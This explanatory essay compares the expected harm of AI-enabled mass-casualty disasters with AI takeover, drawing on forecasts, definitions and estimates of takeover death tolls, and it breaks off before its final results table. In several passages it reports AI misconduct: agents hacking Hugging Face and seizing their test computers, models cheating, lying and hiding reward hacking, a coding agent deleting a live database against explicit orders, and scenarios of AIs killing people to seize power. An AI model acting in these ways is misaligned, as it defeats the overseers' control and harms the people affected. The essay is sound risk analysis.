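# Whether catastrophe-scale AI harms outweigh takeover risk in expected cost

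## The two kinds of harm and how their expected costs are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale in two ways. It could cause a disaster, or help people cause one, that kills millions or even billions but leaves humans in charge of the world. Or AI systems could take control of the world from humans and keep it. Governments, companies and charities have limited money and talent for preventing either. One way to decide how to divide these resources is to compare the expected cost of each outcome, which is the harm it would do multiplied by its probability.

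A pandemic is an example of the first kind of harm. Suppose a small group uses an AI model to help design a new pathogen and releases it, and fifty million people die before health services contain the outbreak. The world then recovers, with humans still running its governments. The death toll matches the low end of the estimate for the 1918 influenza, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts at 50 to 100 million. RAND, an American research institute, has outlined a similar attack, which people rather than an autonomous AI oversee and carry out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

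The second kind of harm is AI takeover. AI systems that already run much of the economy and the armed forces could stop obeying instructions, with no government able to dislodge them. Most people might survive, perhaps comfortably, but neither they nor their descendants would decide anything of consequence. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power while under no human group's control. Misaligned AIs are those that go flagrantly against their developer's intentions. Redwood guesses that about half of the people alive would die in such an event, but the definition does not require any deaths.

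An *AI takeover* is an event in which AI systems that do not share human aims seize effectively all power and humans cannot take it back. A *non-takeover catastrophe* is a disaster that AI causes or enables, with at least about a million deaths or comparable harm, after which humans still hold power. A million deaths is a low threshold compared with the one in some surveys, which cover only a *global catastrophe*, one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The imagined pandemic would kill roughly 0.6% of the world's population, far below the 10% cutoff.

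### Why the question arises

AI abilities arrive unevenly, so systems may be able to do great damage well before any could take power and hold it. A system needs expert knowledge in only one field to help a malicious person make a dangerous pathogen, but it would need many abilities to take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, lists several of them, including long-range planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and copying itself to new hardware. A system would have to combine such abilities over long periods in the real world, tend to use them against its overseers, and have enough access to do so. The systems covered in the report could not do this. They lost track of long tasks, for instance, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

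Misuse of dangerous knowledge appears to be a nearer risk than loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, cites a finding that language models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. It adds that some developers cannot rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models, but it judges that models' abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. In Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about superintelligent AI, also calls human misuse the higher risk for "the next year or two".

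It is unclear how long that order will last, because it rests on a judgement from early 2026 about what agents cannot do, and their abilities are growing quickly. The February Report itself found that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By September, Gulf News had reported that OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models.

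Some people also accept the danger of catastrophe but doubt the danger of takeover. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of AI doom forecasts, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but warns that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with software that has no autonomy. A reader who agrees will put the probability of takeover near zero and the probability of catastrophe well above it. Which has the higher expected cost still depends on how near zero the probability of takeover is and how much worse a takeover would be.

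### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Writers on the subject often confuse three outcomes. *Extinction* means that no humans are left alive. *Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people die. *Existential catastrophe*, the broadest term, covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential.

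In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines why the widest term is needed. She starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, humanity will inevitably die out, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. Second, human extinction need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view if other intelligent, sentient beings took our place and lived as well as we might have. Correcting both faults gives "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This is still too narrow, because it leaves out futures that seem about as bad. For example, a nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to rule the whole world forever.

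Greaves therefore turns to the value of the future. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever humanity would lose by going extinct at once and painlessly. In symbols, with V for how well the world goes and E for an expected value:

E[V] − E[V given the event] > α × (E[V] − E[V given immediate extinction])

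Here α is a large fraction. Greaves mentions 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She adds that "given the event" should refer to what the event would cause, not what it would be evidence for. For example, if people living under a dictatorship discover that it can never fall, the discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictatorship took over.

On this account, a catastrophe can count as permanent even if there is a small chance of reversing it. Greaves counts a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown as an existential catastrophe, and the same reasoning covers a takeover that humans would almost certainly never reverse. The definition leaves open how bad a takeover would be. If the AIs were sentient and flourished, or filled the future with other beings who did, much of the future's value might survive, so any estimate of a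 takeover's harm needs its own argument.

The number of deaths does not determine whether a catastrophe is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a large and healthy population could stay disempowered forever, while survivors of a disaster with extraordinary mortality could be able to rebuild. They also insist that permanence needs separate evidence, because proof that an AI could wreck the world's institutions would not rule out restoring them.

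*Loss of control* is a looser term than any of these, and official documents apply it to events of very different size. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses it for the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines it more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite explicit orders to change nothing arguably fits the first definition but clearly doesn't fit the second.

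Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, use that example in an attempt to sort the phrase out. They went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then graded the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The result is a scale with three degrees:

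- *Deviation* is harm that people can stop easily, below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* is great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximal and permanent, as when humanity goes extinct.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were classified as bounded, including two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war. The other four were all extinction scenarios. The sample is small, and it reflects which scenarios researchers have written about, not how likely they are. The two axes are also not fully independent, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both.

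The larger problem for the comparison with takeover is that Stix and colleagues, in a footnote, leave human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature". Their chart therefore omits takeovers that most people survive, and most of the scenarios it includes are non-takeover catastrophes. An official who funds work on "loss of control" in this sense may be paying mainly for protection against those catastrophes. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that Stix and colleagues never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they note that humans could lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. That is a good reason to sort events by who holds power and to leave the word "control" out of the test.

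### The inequality and the break-even probability

Write C for non-takeover catastrophe and T for takeover, p for the probability of each over the same period, and H for the harm it would do. Catastrophes have the higher expected cost when

p(C) × H(C) > p(T) × H(T)

Dividing both sides by p(T) × H(C) gives the same condition as a comparison of ratios:

p(C) / p(T) > H(T) / H(C)

If a takeover would be 80 times as bad as a catastrophe, catastrophes must be more than 80 times as likely before they cost more. The *break-even probability* is the takeover probability at which the two sides are equal:

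break-even p(T) = p(C) × H(C) / H(T)

Suppose, for illustration, that the 50-million-death pandemic has a 10% chance of happening over some period, and that a takeover would be as bad as 4 billion deaths, half of the people alive. The harm ratio is 80, so the break-even probability of takeover is 10% divided by 80, which is 0.125%, or one in 800. Anyone who thinks takeover is likelier than that should, on these figures, expect more harm from it than from the pandemic. A sceptic's estimate of "well under 1%" doesn't settle the comparison, because it could be above or below 0.125%.

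The break-even probability depends heavily on the inputs. If the pandemic's toll is raised to a billion, the probability rises to 2.5%. If the toll stays at 50 million but the takeover is counted as a thousand times worse, because it would also spoil the lives of people not yet born, the probability falls to one in 800,000.

The product p(C) × H(C) is shorthand for a sum over disasters of different sizes. For example, there might also be a 1% chance of a second, separate pandemic that kills a billion people. The first pandemic contributes 5 million expected deaths and the second 10 million, so with H(T) back at 4 billion, the break-even probability becomes 0.375%. The second pandemic is ten times less likely but accounts for two thirds of the expected deaths. An estimate based on a typical catastrophe can therefore easily miss most of the expected harm. The same is true of an estimate based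 on a typical takeover, because H(T) averages over takeovers with very different death tolls.

Both harms also have to be measured in the same unit. Deaths are a workable unit for a pandemic, but they would count a takeover in which nobody died as harmless, which hardly anyone believes. The comparison therefore needs a way to convert between lost lives and lost power, and there is no agreed way to do this.

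### Hard cases and the counting rule

Redwood Research notes that failed attempts on the way to an AI takeover could kill many people. If an AI system killed several million people in such an attempt but humans kept power, this would be a non-takeover catastrophe, even though its cause, misalignment, is usually associated with takeover. The division between takeover and non-takeover harms therefore does not match the common division between misalignment and misuse, and work on misalignment can reduce the expected harm from both takeover and non-takeover catastrophes.

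A misaligned system might also cause a disaster without seeking power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) allows for this, giving the example of an AI that is unpredictable but pursues no goal. If such a system brought down power grids and a million people died, that would also be a non-takeover catastrophe. If it somehow killed everyone, the existential catastrophe would belong to neither class, because nobody would hold power afterwards. That outcome needs a separate entry.

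The hardest case to classify is a human group that uses AI to seize power over everyone else. Redwood's definition of takeover excludes it because humans control the AIs. Under the test of who holds power, it counts as a non-takeover catastrophe if the harm is large enough, because the rulers are human. But Greaves would count a permanent regime of this kind as an existential catastrophe, and its harm might equal that of an AI takeover. One such regime could far outweigh pandemics and blackouts in the same total, so any estimate that includes it should list it separately.

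The rule classifies each event by who holds power afterwards, regardless of its cause or death toll. Deaths that AI systems cause during a successful takeover count as part of the takeover. A gradual handover that leaves AI systems permanently in charge also counts as a takeover, even if it can't be dated to a particular day.

A catastrophe may also make a later takeover more or less likely, and that effect is counted separately from the harm the catastrophe itself causes. Because p(T) already includes any takeover that an earlier catastrophe made easier, adding that takeover's harm to H(C) would count it twice. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly split the total probability of an existential outcome into a part that involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that does not.

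## How likely each is, according to surveys and forecasts

Most forecasts of AI disasters are about how many people would die. Estimates of takeover come mainly from individual researchers, who use different definitions and time horizons. Neither set of figures can be used directly in the inequality between p(C) and p(T).

### Forecasts by death toll

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that one early round included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists and 60 economists.

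In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the round on catastrophic risk ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The causes that forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. But 62% is not an estimate of p(C), because 50 deaths is one twenty-thousandth of a million, and a single airliner crash could cause that many.

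In a second, more relevant question, the Institute asked for the probability that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, which at the 10% threshold would now mean over 800 million deaths. Experts answered once assuming slow progress, with AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The Institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher under rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the median rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%.

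Without either assumption, the experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' figures were lower, at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg story. According to the same report, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, which would put the superforecasters near 5% by 2100.

In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median as 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is about five times the superforecasters'. The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but that is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, which nobody can score yet.

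The Institute used the same threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and domain experts. The table compares those forecasts with the recent ones.

| Probability that AI causes more than 10% of people to die | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
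| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2026, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has hardly changed in four years of fast AI progress, although their figure for 2030 has risen tenfold. The experts' figure for 2100 has more than halved, but the 2026 panel includes many economists and policy staff, so the fall may have happened only because the Institute asked different people.

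So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers that can be used to compare the two groups' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change.

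The Institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and views about long-run risk were all close to zero, so there is no good reason to throw out either group's estimates based on their record. The record does suggest being wary of forecasts that depend on slow AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI when told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070.

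### The Delphi study and its threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher numbers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 AI risks. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

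On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, a category covering AI systems whose abilities in areas such as deception, hacking or weapons design could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, followed by power centralisation at 18.0%. The experts estimated that "pragmatic" safeguards would cut the two highest probabilities to 12% each and misalignment from about 17% to 9%.

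An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. This definition is a problem because it groups together very different amounts of harm. The value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, is about $10 million in the United States. At that rate, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

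An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting nobody to die. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was to occur over five years, and the question, reproduced in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, did not clearly rule out adding up many small losses. Cybercrime victims, for example, reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. On that forecast, reported losses in one country would pass $100 billion in about four years, though AI would be responsible for only part of them.

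Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds may not be equally severe. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause that much damage every year. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they counted as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about smaller events has the opposite mismatch. If each death is valued at $10 million, its threshold of 50 deaths equals $500 million, which is 1/200 of its alternative threshold of $100 billion.

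Two other features push the Delphi figures up. The figures are means, which a few very worried experts can raise substantially, whereas the Institute reports medians. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be unusually concerned. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The 21.5% is best treated as an upper limit on the probability these experts assign to a million deaths from dangerous capabilities by 2030, and the true figure for deaths alone could be far lower.

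### Estimates of takeover and extinction

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures on takeover in November 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a "high risk" of a takeover within three years, and he too counts takeovers that people survive. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but thinks it remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He also says there is no quantitative model or comparable class of events to work from, so any estimate is a matter of opinion.

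*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports Christiano's view, from an interview the same month, as a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. This is the probability that such a system exists, whereas p(T) also depends on whether it would try to take over and whether it would succeed.

Christiano had published a fuller set of guesses in 2023, and they are unusually useful because one person answered for both kinds of harm:

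- AI takeover had a probability of 22%.
- The probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI was 20%. Takeover accounted for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9.
- The probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that period was 46%. This added the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass death, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

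He warned readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, similar to the roughly even odds given in 2026. The biggest change seems to be in how soon he expects the danger.

Several other researchers gave estimates in September 2026, but these were for extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. He was talking about future systems, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as calling the risk from present models low. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind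 also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

This agreement on 10% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three men spoke during the same public argument, which began when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, and because 10% is a natural round number for a risk that someone finds alarmingly high. But different definitions can't explain the gap between their figures and the survey panel's. Anything that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of people, so a forecaster must consider the death of more than 10% at least as likely as the death of everyone. Hubinger's figure for the next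 decade is more than five times what the median expert gave for the whole period to 2050.

Optimists in the L.A. Times article argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. They add that people have usually fixed past problems before the predicted doom arrived. Christiano disputes the first point. His second lecture lists AI's likely advantages in a conflict, including hacking, persuasion, and control of drones and robots.

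The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a two-month exchange in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median worried participant gave a 20% probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Both figures are probably lower than the same people would have given for takeover, because a takeover that left most people alive in a growing economy would not have counted. The definition required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

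### The case for a very low probability

The best-known argument for expecting a takeover is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with all sorts of goals will seek it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that it conflates three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would actually pursue power. The prediction of takeover depends on the strongest claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this *catastrophic goal pursuit*.

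Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that AI would take over would require showing that it cares very little about what a takeover does to humans.

The usual argument for takeover risk is that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but finds no good argument that they will become severe enough to cause a takeover. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model,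 to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave the right moral reasons.

There is also a mathematical argument, due to Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

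Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward from the best plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, γ is the weight the agent gives to the future, and E is the average. The next step is to compare states by the options they leave open. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, while an agent in a room with several exits can reach many other states. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, keeping options open beats shutting down in at least half of the arrangements, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

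Thorstad raises three objections. First, keeping options open is not the same as disempowering humanity, and an agent whose goal was to help people would want options too. Second, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same mathematics, most agents would go there, so adding Dreamland would be an easy safety measure. If sophisticated agents would see through the trick, then counting options is little help in predicting what they will do. Finally, he argues that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's rewards doesn't help predict which rewards training will produce. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would favour crime, but that doesn't mean the person avoided becoming a criminal by luck.

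The paper gives no probability of takeover, and it can't by itself show that the probability is low, because refuting the leading arguments for a claim does not show that the claim is false. It can still lower a reader's estimate a lot. Every step in the argument for takeover has to hold, so takeover by this route can't be more likely than the least likely step. Someone who gives catastrophic goal pursuit a 1% chance must therefore give takeover by this route at most 1%.

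Christiano in effect replies to Thorstad in his lectures, though without mentioning him. His argument starts from how companies train AI now and needs no premise about goals in general. Training rewards models for high scores, and they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano warned in September that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could lead agents to seek power and conceal what they are doing.

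His main example is the hacking of Hugging Face, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test. The agents were built on language models, so being able to give the right moral reasons in conversation evidently doesn't guarantee good conduct during a task. Breakthrough Journal attributes the agents' behaviour to tactics they had learned, but on Christiano's account those tactics are the danger.

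The incident undermines Thorstad's confidence in moral understanding more than it undermines his main claim. According to the introduction to the lectures, the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Catastrophic goal pursuit requires that ambition. However, Thorstad's argument covers only AI that seeks power, so it does not rule out companies and governments gradually handing over control. For a reader who finds the evidence from training unconvincing, his case justifies a low estimate, but not one close to zero.

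### From separate estimates to pairs

The Delphi study's 21.5% and Hubinger's 10% can't be used to calculate how much more likely a catastrophe is than a takeover, because they cover different outcomes and periods. The Delphi figure includes $100 billion losses by 2030, while Hubinger's covers only extinction, over a decade.

The question about 10% of people dying has a different problem, because it mixes the two sides of the comparison. Panel members who explained how so many people might die mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation, but also a rogue AI that turns on humanity. The experts' estimate of 5% by 2100 therefore includes lethal takeovers. It leaves out takeovers that most people survive, as well as catastrophes that kill between one million and 800 million people.

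Adding up the Delphi risks does not give a total probability of catastrophe, because the risks can overlap. A bioweapon that AI helped to design, for example, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The probabilities of the five risks that the experts rated most severe sum to 89.9%, and those of the 18 risks above 10% sum to more than 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the five would occur, which could be anywhere from 21.5%, if the risks overlapped as much as possible, to 89.9%, if no two ever occurred together.

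Forecasts for different time periods are also hard to reconcile. A 10% chance of extinction in a decade would become about 54% by 2100 if the yearly chance stayed constant. But Christiano said in 2023 that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI being built. On that view, 54% would be far too high, because the yearly chance would rise and then fall. The result also depends on when such AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's forecast for human-level AI.

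A usable comparison therefore needs assumptions. The pairs below all cover the period to 2100. The catastrophe figure covers AI-caused disasters that kill more than 10% of people but leave humans in power.

| Pair | Non-takeover catastrophe | AI takeover | Ratio of catastrophe to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 0.1% | 20 to 1 |
| Middle | 2.5% | 5% | 1 to 2 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 1 to 3 |

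The low pair of estimates uses the sceptics' 0.12% from 2023 for takeover and the superforecasters' 2.4% from 2026 for catastrophe, minus the small part of that 2.4% that comes from lethal takeovers. A reader fully persuaded by Thorstad might put the takeover figure even lower.

The middle pair starts from the experts' 5%. In 2023, Christiano guessed that takeover would account for about half of mass deaths, and his guesses implied that about half of takeovers would kill most people. Applying both proportions gives 2.5% for other catastrophes, 2.5% for lethal takeovers and 5% for takeovers of all kinds. The pair depends heavily on Christiano's view of the causes, which the experts may not share. If takeovers made up only a tenth of the 5%, the pair would become 4.5% for other catastrophes and 1% for takeovers of all kinds, making other catastrophes more likely than takeover.

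For the high pair, the 10% is Christiano's 9% for deaths from other causes, rounded up. The 30% for takeover is higher than the 22% he gave in 2023 because he now sounds more alarmed. It is lower than the even-odds estimate because that estimate assumes developers go as fast as they can.

The catastrophe figure is five times as high in the high row as in the low row, while the takeover figure is 300 times as high. People who disagree about the comparison therefore disagree mostly about how likely takeover is.

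These figures exclude smaller catastrophes, and the surveys give no clear estimate of them. Including them would probably not change the expected number of deaths much. Even if disasters that kill 50 million people were five times as likely as those in the table, they would add 250 million expected deaths for every 800 million or more from the larger ones. The table also leaves out a permanent seizure of power by a human group using AI. The Delphi study's 18% for power centralisation is a poor estimate of that risk, because the category also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

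## The comparison when only people alive today count

Some people give no weight to future generations, perhaps because they hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The simplest version counts only people alive now, about 8.2 billion. This is the most favourable assumption for the view that non-takeover catastrophes deserve more attention, because it limits how bad a takeover can be. A takeover could kill at most 8.2 billion people, and a war or pandemic could kill a large share of that number while leaving humans in charge.

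### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on the subject, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive. This is an average over very different outcomes, including a 25% chance that everyone dies. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he does break the estimate down by three causes of death.

The largest of these risks is industrial expansion. AIs that held all the power might cover the Earth in industry, boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials, and humans would die as a by-product unless the AIs had some reason to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very small motivation could be enough. He gives an 85% chance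 that the AIs have at least that much motivation, and a 20% chance that, if they do, it still fails to save people, for instance because rival AIs are racing each other. So there is roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and works. After some adjustments, such as for AIs that care a lot about humans, he arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. On average, expansion kills about 30% of people.

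People could also die in the takeover itself, if killing them helped the AIs take or keep power. In cases where expansion does not kill everyone, Greenblatt guesses that this would kill 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Finally, the AIs might actively want people dead, perhaps because training left them with strange goals about humans. He thinks this is unlikely, with an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

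Together these come to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about 50%. "Death" here includes fates a person would consider about as bad, such as an AI rewiring someone's brain without consent.

Readers mostly objected to the inference that an AI would devote a small share of its resources to humans if it cared slightly about them. One argued that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI that mildly preferred a living Earth might give it up in the same way, because even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and the AI would have other uses for a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of whatever one has,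 however much that is, which is stronger than a mild preference. He thinks humans have this motivation, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The reader answered that this describes humans well but is a poor fit for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The objection has some force, because Greenblatt's main evidence for this kind of caring is that humans have it. His estimate also depends heavily on trade. He attributes about 60% of the AIs' motivation to the prospect that aliens, or other beings whose existence the AIs could only infer, would reward them for keeping humans alive. In a later comment, he put the chance that AIs would care enough without any reward at about 35%. A reader who accepts that figure but dismisses trade with aliens should expect roughly three quarters of people to die. Everyone would die in the 65% of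 cases where the AIs have no reason to spare humans, and the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people in the rest. Greenblatt has also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to about 35%. One reader, commenting on the copy of the notes on Redwood Research's site, gave at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little, counting trade.

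*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare humans would kill them, but he doubts that AIs would be so indifferent.

Levin raises a different problem in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*: a takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths jump. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He estimates that a takeover would, in expectation, kill around 89% of people.

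These disagreements affect the comparison only modestly, because going from 50% to 89% less than doubles the harm. Greenblatt says the difference between 25% and 90% probably shouldn't change what anyone does.

### Expected deaths and the break-even probability

If a takeover kills half of 8.2 billion people in expectation, its harm is 4.1 billion deaths, and a 10% risk of it means 410 million expected deaths. A 20% risk of a disaster that kills a million people means 200,000. The break-even probability of takeover is therefore

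200,000 / 4.1 billion ≈ 0.005%

or about one in 20,000. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exchange, whose median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI was 0.12%, were more than twenty times above that. It would take 410 million-death disasters to match the expected deaths from a 10% takeover risk.

Larger disasters raise the break-even probability of takeover. A 10% risk of one that kills a tenth of humanity means 82 million expected deaths and a break-even probability of 2%. A sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is now well below that, while Christiano's 22% is far above it. The break-even probability falls to 1.1% if takeovers kill 89% of people and rises to 4% if they kill 25%.

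The results below use the three pairs of probabilities built from the surveys and forecasts. They assume that each catastrophe kills 820 million people, about the minimum for a global catastrophe, and that each takeover kills 4.1 billion.

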